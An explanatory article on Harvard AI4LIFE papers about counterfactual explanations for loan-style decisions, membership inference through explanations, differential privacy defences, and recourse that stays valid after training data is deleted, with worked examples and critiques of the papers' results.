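# Harvard's AI4LIFE group on model explanations, training-data privacy and the right to be forgotten

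## Explaining a decision, and why privacy gets in the way

When a bank uses a machine-learning model to decide on loan applications, the applicants it turns down may want to know why, and what they would have to change to be approved. The past customers whose records the bank used to build the model may want it to keep their personal data, such as incomes, debts and repayment histories, confidential or to erase them. Lawyers and computer scientists often read the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, as protecting both interests, through a right to explanation and a right to be forgotten.

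The groups overlap. Someone who paid off a loan five years ago may have a record in the training data, the past examples a computer used to work out the model's numerical settings. The same person may now apply again and be refused.

Honouring one right can make the other harder to honour. When the bank explains a refusal, it reveals something about the model, which it built from its customers' records. To erase a customer's record thoroughly, the bank has to change the model, so the explanations it has already sent out describe the old one.

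Two 2023 papers involving AI4LIFE, Himabindu Lakkaraju's research group at Harvard University, examine these problems in technical detail. Lakkaraju describes the group's field as "trustworthy and regulatable AI" on the personal page *Hima Lakkaraju*. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2023) asked whether an outsider could use explanations to find out whose records trained a model. Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023), in a paper on reconciling the two rights, looked for explanations that still hold after customers have their data deleted. Martin Pawelczyk was then finishing a doctorate at the University of Tübingen and has held a tenure-track professorship at the University of Vienna since February 2026. Seth Neel, then at Harvard, joined Google Research in 2025, according to Neel's SAFR AI Lab. Jiaqi Ma is now an assistant professor at the University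 of Illinois School of Information Sciences. Satyapriya Krishna went from a Harvard doctorate to a research post at Amazon, according to Lakkaraju's CV. Lakkaraju is an assistant professor in Harvard's business school and computer science department.

### Counterfactual explanations

Feature-attribution methods, of which LIME and SHAP are the best known, explain a model's decision by scoring how much each item of a person's data counted towards it. Both AI4LIFE papers deal with a more practical method, the *counterfactual explanation*, which describes changes to a person's data that would have turned an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been a certain amount higher and their debt a certain amount lower. The changes themselves are called *recourse*, though researchers use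 the two terms almost interchangeably.

Almost any application has many counterfactuals. A tenfold salary would satisfy most lenders, but it is useless as advice. So researchers usually ask for the nearest one, and Krishna and colleagues write this down as an optimisation problem. Let x₀ stand for the applicant's data and f(x) for the score that the model gives to any set of data x, with approval at a score of 0 or more. Then the counterfactual is the x that solves:

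minimise ‖x − x₀‖₂ subject to f(x) ≥ 0

The double bars with the subscript 2 denote ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each item. The goal is to reach the favourable decision while changing as little as possible.

Take a lender with a very simple model, which looks only at income and debt, both in thousands of dollars:

score = 0.05 × income − 0.1 × debt − 1

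An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and the lender says no. The applicant needs another 0.5 to reach 0. An extra thousand of income adds 0.05 to the score, while paying off a thousand of debt adds 0.1, twice as much. The shortest route to approval follows the same proportion, cutting debt by two thousand for every extra thousand of income. Each such step adds 0.25, so two steps raise the score to 0, at an income of 32 and a debt of 6. The distance is √(2² + 4²), or about 4.47.

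This distance between a person's data and the counterfactual issued to them is the *counterfactual distance*. It is also the usual measure of what a recourse costs the person who has to carry it out, though it is a crude one, since it assumes that earning another thousand is exactly as hard as repaying a thousand. Other measures can pick out other advice:

| Income | Debt | Score | Straight-line distance | Sum of the changes |
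|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (now) | 10 (now) | −0.5 | – | – |
| 32 | 6 | 0 | 4.47 | 6 |
| 30 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If the lender adds up the changes (the L1 distance), the best advice is to leave income alone and pay off 5 of debt. This measure tends to favour *sparse* recourse, which alters few items and may well be easier for people to follow.

People also can't act on advice to change their race or sex, so Pawelczyk and colleagues restrict the search to plausible or actionable counterfactuals. If our applicant could not pay down any debt, only the last row would remain, and the cost would more than double. Even an allowed change may be harder to isolate than it looks in the arithmetic, because one thing in a person's life affects another. A second job, for example, raises income but may also require a car loan. Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues have therefore argued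 for including cause and effect in the search.

With a linear score like this one, where each item counts for a fixed amount, an exact formula gives the nearest counterfactual. A neural network has a curved and irregular boundary between approval and refusal, and no such formula exists. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore start from a looser version of the problem, which they take from earlier work by Wachter and colleagues:

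minimise ℓ(f(x′), 1) + λ · c(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's data and x′ is the candidate counterfactual. The penalty ℓ grows as the model's output falls further short of a clear approval (coded as 1), c measures the effort of getting from x to x′, and λ sets how much weight c gets relative to ℓ. A large λ keeps the required effort low but may leave the suggestion short of approval, while a small λ may let the search carry on well past the boundary.

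The privacy experiments use three search methods. SCFE, the method of Wachter and colleagues, starts at the applicant's data and uses gradient descent, moving in the direction in which this combined penalty falls fastest. GS samples random points around the applicant until it finds one that the model approves. C-CHVAE first trains a generative model, a network that learns to produce records resembling the real ones. It then searches that network's compressed representation, so that the result describes a plausible person rather than, for example, a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. Pawelczyk and colleagues set up all three to prefer sparse recourse. None of them is guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual when the model is a neural network, so two methods can give the same applicant different advice, at different distances from the applicant's data.

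### Membership inference and differential privacy

*Membership inference* means working out whether a given person's record was in a model's training data. It is possible because models tend to fit the examples they were trained on better than new ones. Most tests measure the model's error on a record, and an unusually small error suggests that the record was in the training data.

The tester must already hold a person's data to run the test, but finding out that the person is in the training set also reveals whatever the people in that set have in common. One of the datasets that Pawelczyk and colleagues used covers diabetic patients from 130 US hospitals. It has 42 items per patient, including length of stay and test results, and the task is to predict whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. An employer or insurer who establishes that a named person's record helped to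 train the model learns that the person has diabetes, because everybody in the dataset does.

Someone who holds all 42 items, including the test results, could probably have guessed anyway. The danger is greater when harmless-looking data can be used to reveal that a person belongs to a sensitive group. Suppose our lender had built its model only from customers who once fell behind on their payments. A landlord or former spouse might know a customer's income and debt but might not know about the missed payments, which a successful membership test would reveal.

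The standard mathematical protection is *differential privacy*, which limits how much one person's record can change the distribution of what an organisation releases. Imagine two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's record. Call the whole procedure M, from the training data through to the published result. M is differentially private, at a level set by a number epsilon (ε), if for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

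Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The organisation must be nearly as likely to publish any given result if the person's record is changed or removed. The parameter epsilon (ε) sets how close the two probabilities must be. At ε = 0.1, no result can be more than about 1.11 times as likely under one dataset as under the other, so anyone looking at the result learns very little about whether the record was there. At ε = 1, the factor is 2.72. At ε = 5, it is 148, which is too loose for the guarantee alone to provide much protection.

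For the lender, the published result is the explanation, "income 32, debt 6". The definition requires the procedure to involve chance. Suppose the lender always computes the exact nearest counterfactual, and one customer's record shifts the answer from (32, 6) to (32.1, 5.8). Then the answer (32, 6) is certain with one dataset and impossible with the other, and no value of epsilon, however large, satisfies the definition. So the lender has to add random noise, either while training the model or while producing the explanation. Noise makes the model less accurate or the advice less suitable, and how much of either a lender can tolerate is a practical question that the definition doesn't settle.

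Differential privacy is also meant only to hide whether any one person contributed data, and it leaves general patterns visible. A differentially private model of hospital readmissions can still show that patients with long stays are more likely to be readmitted early, and anyone can apply that pattern to a patient whose record was never in the data.

### Machine unlearning

A customer can ask a lender to erase a record as well as keep it secret. With machine learning, erasing it takes more than deleting a row from a database. Training chooses the model's settings to minimise the average error over all n records, so each record influences the settings slightly, and that influence remains after the row is deleted. Krishna and colleagues interpret the right to be forgotten as covering an organisation's models as well as its databases, which would require the lender to remove that influence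 too.

The sure way to do this is to retrain the model from scratch without the record. That takes almost no time for a two-item loan score, but it can be expensive for a large network, and it may have to be repeated as more deletion requests arrive. *Machine unlearning* methods update a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been used, ideally without full retraining. Research on these methods has mostly focused on making the update fast. Krishna and colleagues knew of only one earlier study, which Pawelczyk had also worked on, of what happens to people who are relying on the old model's explanations.

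### Where the duties collide

An explanation may expose a training record. The applicant's distance of 4.47 depends on where the model's boundary lies, which was determined by past customers' records. If the applicant is one of those customers, the distance may partly reflect their own record. Pawelczyk and colleagues used this possibility to build a membership test, which tries to tell whether a person's record was in the training data. It requires only the person's data, a single counterfactual and, in its more elaborate form, similar data on which to train comparison models. It does not require the model's score or its error on the record, so a lender that keeps its model private but gives rejected applicants honest explanations could still reveal something about its training data. In their set-up, the person at risk is the one who received the explanation, not another customer.

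Deleting a record may invalidate an explanation already given. Krishna and colleagues describe a user who is told to raise their salary by 5,000 to get a loan and starts working towards it. Meanwhile, other people ask for their data to be deleted, and the lender updates its model. When the user comes back with the higher salary, the lender refuses them again.

With an income of 32 and a debt of 6, our applicant scores exactly 0, the minimum for approval, so any update that lowers the score at that point, however slightly, means a second refusal. The same problem arises with any continuous score, because the nearest approved point always lies on the boundary, and reaching a point further inside would require a larger change. The lender could leave a margin by asking for more than the minimum, but the applicant would then have to make a larger change to allow for deletions that other people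 requested.

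## Testing and limiting what explanations reveal about training data

The membership test of Pawelczyk and colleagues starts from the counterfactual distance, which is 4.47 for the applicant in the loan example. Training tends to push the boundary between approval and rejection away from past customers' records. A rejected applicant whose record was in the training data will therefore often need a bigger change to be approved than a similar applicant whose record was not.

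The reasoning depends on the old record agreeing with the new decision. Training pushes the boundary further from the applicant if the record shows a default, but pulls it closer if the record shows a loan repaid in full.

Pawelczyk and colleagues recount that other researchers had already extracted private information from explanations. Reza Shokri and colleagues (2021) used feature-attribution scores to infer whether a person's data was in the training set. This works because scores that vary widely tend to accompany uncertain predictions, which are more common for people outside the training data. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues (2020) trained a close copy of a model on its decisions and counterfactual explanations for many inputs.

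### The distance test

The simple version compares the counterfactual distance c(x, x′) with a fixed cut-off τ:

member if c(x, x′) ≥ τ, non-member if c(x, x′) < τ

Its weakness is that some people are a long way from approval whoever is in the training data. An applicant with no income and huge debts would exceed almost any cut-off. The more elaborate version, a likelihood-ratio test, therefore asks whether the distance is unusual *for this applicant*:

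1. The tester collects several sets of similar records that don't include the applicant, and trains a shadow model on each.
2. For each shadow model, the tester computes a counterfactual for the applicant and notes its distance.
3. The tester fits a log-normal distribution to these distances, which means taking their logarithms and fitting a bell curve to the results.
4. The tester chooses an acceptable false positive rate, such as 1%, and flags the applicant if the real distance is larger than 99% of that distribution.

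A full likelihood ratio would divide the probability of the observed distance for a member by its probability for a non-member. To estimate the probability for a member, the tester would have to train a new set of models for each person tested, with that person's record included. Pawelczyk and colleagues thought this would take too much computation, so they estimated only the non-member probability, which can use the same set of shadow models for everyone.

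Suppose the shadow models give our applicant a median distance of 3, and the logarithms of the distances have a standard deviation of 0.25. The cut-off is then 3 × e^(0.25z), which is 4.13 for a 10% false positive rate (z = 1.28) and 5.37 for a 1% rate (z = 2.33). The real distance of 4.47 would be flagged at 10% but not at 1%. About one in eighteen non-members would have a distance at least that large.

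Algorithm 1 in the paper has a misprint that would affect anyone programming the test from it. It labels large distances "non-member" and small ones "member", which contradicts both equation 3 and the paper's discussion of the results.

### Results on real and synthetic records

Pawelczyk and colleagues tried both versions on the hospital data described earlier (Diabetes) and on two financial datasets. Adult has 14 items per person from the 1994 US census and is used to predict whether income exceeds $50,000. HELOC has 23 items per person on people with home equity lines of credit and is used to predict repayment. For each dataset, the model's owner trained a neural network on 5,000 records, and the tester used another 5,000 for shadow models. The tester then had to classify rejected people as members or non-members, with each equally likely.

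The likelihood-ratio test gave these results:

| Data | Search method | AUC | Members found at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | SCFE | 0.499 | 1.58% |
| Adult | GS | 0.510 | 0.95% |
| Adult | C-CHVAE | 0.507 | 1.34% |
| HELOC | SCFE | 0.583 | 1.35% |
| HELOC | GS | 0.503 | 3.72% |
| HELOC | C-CHVAE | 0.679 | 5.13% |
| Diabetes | SCFE | 0.505 | 1.13% |
| Diabetes | GS | 0.505 | 1.59% |

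Guessing would find 1% of members at that false positive rate. C-CHVAE found no counterfactuals for Diabetes. On Adult and Diabetes, the AUC of both versions stays between 0.497 and 0.510, about what guessing would give, so the paper's claim of substantial leakage depends on the HELOC results. For GS on HELOC, the AUC is also close to 0.5, yet the last column shows that the test finds nearly four times as many members as guessing would. That column matters because an average over everybody can hide a small group whom a tester can identify with more confidence.

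The best result, for HELOC with C-CHVAE, came from reversing the rule and flagging unusually *short* distances. C-CHVAE takes its counterfactuals from a generative model, and such models tend to produce records that lie closer to their training examples than to other people's data. A member may therefore receive a nearby counterfactual even though training has pushed the boundary away. Pawelczyk and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation but did not test it separately. A tester could find out which direction to use by trying the test on their own models, since they would know whose records those models were trained on.

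The HELOC network had memorised its training data, classifying 100% of the training records correctly but only 67% of new ones. Overfitting of this kind helps a membership test, but it can't fully explain the results. The Diabetes network had an even wider gap, 91% against 53%, yet the test achieved almost nothing on it.

Experiments with artificial data suggest that explanations leak more about training data when each record has more items. With simple linear models, SCFE counterfactuals and 5,000 training records, the distances for members and non-members differed more as the number of items rose from 100 to 7,000. The likelihood-ratio test beat tests that use the model's error and the person's true outcome, although simple cut-offs overtook it once there were as many items as training records. With neural networks, enlarging the model made little difference at 50 items per record, but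 at 150 it made the likelihood-ratio test much more successful. All three real datasets have fewer than 50 items, so they may understate the risk for a lender that uses hundreds. However, these datasets don't follow the pattern, since Diabetes has the most items but HELOC leaks the most.

### How often a flag is right

How often a flag is right depends on how many of the people tested were in the training data. In the best HELOC result, about 84% of the flags are right when there are equal numbers of members and non-members. But if a tester has the data and counterfactuals of 100,000 rejected people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data, the same rates would flag 51 members and 990 non-members. Only about 5% of those flags would be right, which is still five times better than picking names at random. A flag would be more reliable for a former spouse who already knows that someone once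 borrowed from the lender, because that person is much more likely to have been in the training data.

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found the same weakness in a leading test that uses the model's confidence in the correct answer. Earlier studies had used overfitted models, set the test's cut-offs with the help of the target's own training data and assumed that half of the candidates were members. Jebreel and Sánchez used standard precautions against overfitting, set the cut-offs from shadow models and assumed that at most 10% of candidates were members. The share of flags that were correct, nearly perfect before, often fell much lower. At very low false positive rates, the test also flagged different candidates from one training run to the next. They worked mostly with images and did not examine counterfactual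 distances, but the HELOC experiment resembles the earlier studies in similar ways. Its model had memorised the training set, candidates had equal odds of being members, and the success rates were read off a curve of all possible cut-offs, so nobody had to choose one in advance.

### Learning from a collection of explanations

Limiting each applicant to one explanation may not protect a lender's training data, because somebody could pool the explanations given to many people. Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what such pooling could reveal in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*. Without using the model, their test checks whether the released counterfactuals lie unusually close to a particular person's data, compared with 500 similar records from outside the training set, and combines the results of several such checks. It can expose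 any past customer, including one who never asked for an explanation.

They ran this test on four datasets with four ways of generating counterfactuals. On COMPAS, which has eight items of data on each of 6,172 people and is used to predict reoffending, the AUC was between 0.60 and 0.69. On Adult, HELOC and a newer census dataset, it was between 0.49 and 0.53.

Part of the COMPAS result may be an artefact. The data has only eight items per person, so many people have identical profiles. Babaei and colleagues excluded from the non-member group anyone whose data matched a training record, which would leave that group with rarer profiles. A test could then do better than guessing just by telling common profiles from rare ones.

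The low scores elsewhere don't prove that explanations are safe either. One of the four generators, included as a check, returns a real training record as the counterfactual. Its AUC outside COMPAS was at most 0.534 because most members' records never came up as explanations, even though every explanation disclosed one customer's data to another. At a 1% false positive rate on HELOC, the test still found 4.7% of members, close to the best result for the distance test.

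Babaei and colleagues also reran the distance test, and its AUC was between 0.471 and 0.506 in 14 of 16 settings. The two exceptions, 0.572 and 0.652, were both on COMPAS. Their article repeats the misprinted rule that large distances indicate non-members, but doesn't show whether their code follows it. If it does, the correct scores for those 14 settings are 0.494 to 0.529, which is still close to guessing. The rerun therefore gives little evidence that ordinary counterfactuals leak much through their distance, but it left out C-CHVAE, the method with the strongest original result.

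### Limiting the leak

A lender can take some precautions with little effort. It can avoid explanations that copy real customers' records, and it can curb overfitting, which Jebreel and Sánchez found weakens membership tests without making the models less accurate. It can also run the distance test on its own model. Because it knows whose records it used for training, it can directly compare those people's distances with the distances of people it left out. But even if the test can't tell the two groups apart, somebody may later invent one that can.

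Differential privacy gives a limit that holds for every test. If the whole procedure that produces the explanation is private at level ε, a test can flag members at most e^ε times as often as non-members:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate

Pawelczyk and colleagues derive from this a limit on *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of members that a test flags and the share of non-members that it clears:

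balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (1 − e^−ε)/2

The limit is 0.697 at ε = 0.5 and 0.816 at ε = 1, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Applying the definition in both directions gives a somewhat tighter limit of e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 0.731 at ε = 1. The inequality for the two rates is more informative when false positives must be rare. At ε = 1, a test with a 1% false positive rate can find at most 2.7% of members, about half the share that the best HELOC test found.

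Protecting training data can make a model much less accurate. *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (Huang, Swoopes and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from Lakkaraju's group, tested two defences on logistic regression, which uses a linear score like our lender's. One defence adds noise during training. Any explanation computed from the resulting private model and the applicant's own data is also private, because further calculation can't undo the protection unless it uses the training records again. Membership tests then did roughly no better than guessing, but at ε = 1 the model's accuracy on new HELOC records fell from 0.851 to 0.565, not far above a coin toss.

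Their other defence, Laplace recourse, leaves the model alone and adds noise to the explanation. The lender takes the predicted probability of approval, adds random noise of typical size 1/ε, moves any result below 0 or above 1 back to the nearest limit, and converts it into a noisy score f′(x). It then computes the recommended change with the usual formula for a linear model:

change = −f′(x) / ‖w‖² × w

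Here w is the list of the model's weights, which in the loan example are 0.05 for income and −0.1 for debt. Huang and colleagues argue that the result is private because every step after the noise is added is just further calculation. But this calculation uses the original weights, which come directly from the training records, so their proof doesn't cover it.

In the loan example, the recommended change in debt is always exactly twice the change in income, in the opposite direction, however much noise the lender adds. If adding one customer's record would change that ratio to 2.01, a single explanation could reveal whether the record was in the training data. The method defeated the distance test in their experiments because the noise hides the length of the change, but it doesn't hide the direction. Using privately trained weights would fix the proof, but it would also bring back the accuracy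 loss that the method was meant to avoid.

The noise also makes the advice less useful. For an applicant with a predicted probability of 0.3, noise at ε = 1 pushes about 62% of results to 0 or 1, where the score is infinite and the formula gives no usable advice. Others fall between 0.5 and 1 and treat the applicant as already approved, leaving only about 22% that lead to a finite change in the right direction. Huang and colleagues noticed that results clustered at 0 and 1 and found that distances were closer to the originals at ε values of 5, 10 and 20, but at those levels even a valid guarantee would provide very little privacy.

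More recently, *Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) combined private training with active learning, which trains the model on a smaller set of especially informative records. On brainwave recordings, with both defences at ε = 5, 68% of members stayed hidden from an attacker who could query only the model's predicted probabilities. That fell to 44% when the attacker could also query counterfactuals. With private training alone at ε = 1, counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 26% to 43%. Accuracies below 50% are hard to interpret, since with equal numbers of members and non-members an attacker could do better by reversing every guess.

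The counterfactuals in that study came from NICE, which starts from the nearest training record with a different decision and copies values from it. Because NICE uses the raw records, the model's privacy guarantee did not cover the counterfactuals.

*Privacy-Preserving Algorithmic Recourse* (Pentyala, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presents PrivRecourse, a method that protects both steps. The lender trains a private model and separately groups its customers into clusters, adding noise so that the cluster centres are also private. It then links neighbouring centres into a network. A rejected applicant starts at the nearest centre and follows the shortest route to one that the model approves, which gives a series of changes to make instead of a single large one. The lender can answer any number of applicants this way without weakening the privacy guarantee. If it added fresh noise to each answer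 instead, the epsilons would add up, so ten explanations at ε = 0.5 could reveal as much as one at ε = 5.

The private models reached an accuracy of 80.5% on Adult at ε = 1 and 70.5% on HELOC at ε = 3, using five items per person and more training records than Huang and colleagues had. Private training therefore doesn't have to ruin a model's accuracy, at least if the lender can work with few items per person and has many records. However, the advice became more demanding. On Adult, the average step was more than twice as long as in the non-private method that the private one builds on. In one example, a 41-year-old's route to a predicted high income involved reaching age 52 and cutting working hours from 40 to 24 a week, while the non-private route stopped at age 48.

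The clustering adds 1 to ε, for a total of 2 for Adult and 4 for HELOC. At ε = 4, the limit on balanced accuracy is 0.99, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The explanations may be safer in practice, but Pentyala and colleagues measured the quality of the advice and reported no membership test.

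## Issuing explanations that survive data deletion

Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues, working outside the Harvard group, were the first to measure how much deletion requests can damage existing explanations. In *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022), they looked for the deletions that would invalidate the most recourses and found that a handful of deletions could invalidate many of them.

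### Why a few records matter so much

For a linear model fitted by least squares, an exact formula gives the effect of deleting one record. If w is the list of weights with record i and w₋ᵢ the list without it, then:

w − w₋ᵢ = (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ × rᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

X is the table of training data, and xᵢ is the record's row. The residual rᵢ is the difference between the person's true outcome and the model's prediction. The leverage hᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how unusual the record is. Deleting a record changes the weights most when the record is unusual and poorly fitted, and not at all when the model fits it perfectly.

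Suppose a model has a single weight and ten training records, nine with the value 1 and one with the value 3. If the prediction error is the same size for the unusual record as for an ordinary one, deleting the unusual record changes the weight by a third of that error, while deleting the ordinary one changes it by a seventeenth.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this on HELOC and on a survey of 21,790 US law students, where the task was to predict first-year grades. Everyone with a predicted score below the median received a recourse meant to raise their score to the median. To find damaging deletions, the team tried removing each training record in turn, deleted the one that invalidated the most recourses, and repeated the search up to 14 times.

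The chosen deletions invalidated up to 95% of recourses, but the paper is inconsistent about how many deletions this took. The abstract gives two and the introduction one. The results section gives five for linear models and about nine for a mathematical idealisation of a very wide neural network. The results section's figures are safer because they describe the plotted curves. Random deletions invalidated far fewer recourses.

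The recourses were probably so fragile because the search aimed for the median itself, which meant one small shift could undo most of them at once. The 95% figure is also a worst case, since customers don't coordinate their deletion requests to invalidate recourses.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest leaving the most critical records out of the training data from the start. Removing the 15 most critical lowered the share of invalidated recourses by up to six percentage points. That is a modest gain, and the lender would lose data on unusual customers, for whom its model may already be least accurate.

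### How ROCERF works

ROCERF, the method of Krishna and colleagues, aims far enough past the boundary to survive the worst k deletions. It starts from the usual search for the nearest counterfactual but makes the condition much stricter:

minimise ‖x − x₀‖₂ subject to f_w(x) ≥ 0 for every way w of deleting k records

There are about 8.25 trillion ways to delete k = 5 records from a training set of 1,000, and each would produce its own retrained model. That is too many to train, so ROCERF estimates what each model would do.

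Training ends when the pulls of all the records on the model's settings cancel out. The gradient gᵢ measures the pull of record i, and the Hessian H measures how sharply the average error curves as the settings move. Without record i, the remaining pulls no longer balance, and the settings shift by roughly H⁻¹gᵢ/n. Multiplying by β(x), the sensitivity of the score at x to each setting, gives the record's influence term:

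aᵢ(x) = β(x)ᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

new score ≈ f(x) + (1/n) × (sum of aᵢ(x) over the deleted records)

The lender calculates the gradients and the Hessian once and reuses them for every applicant.

Because the estimated effects simply add up, the worst k deletions are the k records with the lowest influence terms. One condition can therefore replace all 8.25 trillion:

f(x) + (1/n) × (sum of the k lowest aᵢ(x)) ≥ δ

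Here δ is a safety margin for errors in the estimate. If at least k of the terms are negative, the condition also covers fewer deletions.

Suppose our lender has 1,000 records, chooses k = 5, and finds that the five lowest terms add up to −50. Deleting those five records would lower the score by 50/1,000, or 0.05. The applicant who reached an income of 32 and a debt of 6 would then score −0.05 instead of 0, and the lender would refuse them again. To be safe, they need a score of 0.05 under the present model. If the influence terms stay fixed, the nearest such point is an income of 32.2 and a debt of 5.6, at a distance of 4.92 instead of 4.47. In practice the terms vary with the applicant's data, so ROCERF recalculates them during the search.

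To carry out the search, ROCERF turns the condition into a penalty. Writing F(x) for the left-hand side of the condition, it solves:

minimise λ × max(δ − F(x), 0)² + ‖x − x₀‖₂

A small λ gives advice that requires only small changes but doesn't reach the target. ROCERF doubles λ until the solution meets the condition, then uses a binary search, halving the remaining range each time, to find the smallest λ that still meets it.

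Anyone programming the method should check the final answer, because with a squared penalty the exact solution always falls slightly short of the target, by about 0.004 in the loan example at λ = 1,000. The printed algorithm also returns the solution from the failing end of the binary search. Setting the penalty's target a little higher and returning the last solution that passed would fix both problems.

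### What the safer advice costs

Krishna and colleagues prove a guarantee for regularised logistic regression, which adds a penalty on large weights during training. If a solution exists, it stays valid after any k deletions, and its cost is limited:

ROCERF distance ≤ ordinary distance + kC / (n‖θ‖₂)

Here θ is the list of weights and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the number of records. In the loan example, the extra distance of 0.45 corresponds to C = 10. With 10,000 records and the same influence terms, the extra distance would be 0.045.

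The theorem requires the data and the weights to be bounded in size, and δ to be large enough to cover the error in the estimate. Krishna and colleagues set δ to 0 in their main experiments, so their good results come from a version without the margin that the proof requires.

They compared ROCERF with SCFE, which doesn't account for model changes, and with ROAR, an earlier method from Lakkaraju's group. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju designed ROAR to find recourse that survives small shifts in a model, whatever the cause (*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, 2021). A lender using ROAR has to guess how large a shift its customers' deletions could produce, whereas with ROCERF it only has to specify how many records might be deleted.

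The tests used Adult, German Credit (1,000 people with 60 features each) and a dataset of 18,876 US defendants. Krishna and colleagues call the third dataset COMPAS, though it is about bail and differs from the 6,172-person dataset described earlier. They set k to 0.5% of the training records, deleted between 0.5% and 5% of the records at random, and retrained the model 100 times at each deletion rate.

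With logistic regression, ROCERF's validity was 100% in almost every setting, even when far more than k records were deleted. Random deletions are a fairly easy test because they rarely remove together the records whose loss does the most damage, so the team also chose deletions one by one to do the most harm. Validity stayed at 100% on all three datasets with up to 0.5% of the data deleted, the level ROCERF was set for.

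The average distances were:

| Model | Data | SCFE | ROAR | ROCERF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | German Credit | 0.82 | 1.45 | 1.35 |
| Logistic regression | COMPAS | 0.78 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| Logistic regression | Adult | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.14 |
| Neural network | German Credit | 1.18 | 3.84 | 2.76 |
| Neural network | COMPAS | 0.97 | 1.09 | 3.07 |
| Neural network | Adult | 1.00 | 4.07 | 4.06 |

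For logistic regression, protection added 10% to 12% to the cost on the two larger datasets and 65% on German Credit. For neural networks, ROCERF's cost was two to four times SCFE's. Its weakest result was on COMPAS, where its cost was nearly three times ROAR's, although more of its explanations survived. On Adult, ROCERF and ROAR had about the same validity and cost. The German Credit network had rejected only 27 people in the test set, and every method reached 100% validity after the larger deletions, so those results are weak evidence for comparing the methods.

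### Where the guarantee stops

Krishna and colleagues conclude that ROCERF allows both rights to be enforced at once. That claim about the technical problem is reasonable for a lender with a logistic regression model, many records and few deletions, but much weaker outside those conditions.

A safe counterfactual may not exist. The team always found one for the linear models they tried, but a lender that limits its advice to realistic changes has fewer options. If our applicant can't reduce their debt, the safe income is 41 instead of 40. If 40 is also the most they could plausibly earn, the lender has no safe advice to give. Moving further past the boundary may also make the worst deletions more damaging, since the influence terms depend on the applicant's data.

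The proof for neural networks assumes, among other things, that the Hessian has a well-behaved inverse for every choice of settings. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption for very complex models. To save computation, they also propose running ROCERF on a simple linear model that LIME fits around each applicant. A guarantee for the linear model doesn't automatically apply to the network that makes the decision.

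The guarantee also covers only deletions, and lenders retrain their models for many other reasons. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) measured how much different updates alter a small neural network's decisions on four datasets. Deleting 1% to 10% of the training records at random changed 1.87% of predictions on average. Adding new records changed 2.18%, and retraining on the same data from a new random starting point changed 4.57%. So if a lender erases a record by retraining a network from a new starting point, the new starting point may change more decisions than the deletion does.

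Kostrzewa and Zięba found that protection against one kind of change often fails against another, though they did not test ROCERF. On breast cancer data, a method called APΔS kept 94% of its counterfactuals valid after slight changes to the network's settings, but only 11% after the network was retrained from a new starting point. The most dependable method, RobX, kept at least 99.4% valid under every kind of change, but on HELOC its advice was two to three times as demanding as that of the basic Wachter method. RobX also moves its counterfactuals towards real training records of people with favourable decisions, which could reveal something about those people.

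Other recent work offers guarantees for wider classes of change. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) presents an algorithm that always finds the best robust recourse for generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, whereas earlier methods could return a worse one. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, look for counterfactuals for which a model predicts approval with high confidence and little uncertainty, and give probabilistic guarantees that these will survive updates. Neither guarantee is stated in terms of the number of deleted records, the quantity a lender handling deletion requests could most easily estimate.

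### Who should bear the cost

All these methods require more of the applicant in case the lender changes its model. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) found in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* that this extra effort is also unevenly distributed. A recourse is more likely to survive if it leads to a region of the data where favourable outcomes clearly dominate, and such regions tend to reflect the behaviour of the majority. In tests of ROAR and two newer methods on 36 datasets, higher validity generally went with larger gaps between demographic groups in the effort recourse required, especially when the comparison accounted for how often the model rejects each group.

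They propose that the lender share the burden. Several retrained models are often about equally accurate, and the lender can pick the one that honours the most explanations already issued. If each model independently has a probability p of approving an applicant who has followed the advice, the chance that at least one of m models does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^m

With p = 0.6, three models raise the chance from 60% to 93.6%. That calculation is for a single applicant, but a lender needs one model for everybody. In the experiments, choosing the best of 10 or 100 models raised validity, mostly where it had been moderate, but not always to 100%. Ganesh and colleagues point out that explanations may stay valid for the same number of people under two models, but not for the same people, and the lender would have to choose between them.

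A lender could avoid that choice by approving everyone who follows its advice, whatever score the new model gives them. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, whose work popularised counterfactual explanations, suggested in 2018 that organisations "could contractually agree" to do this for a specified period, according to Ferrario and Loi (2020) in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe the proposal as a call for the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise. The quoted wording is weaker because it lets organisations choose whether to make that promise.

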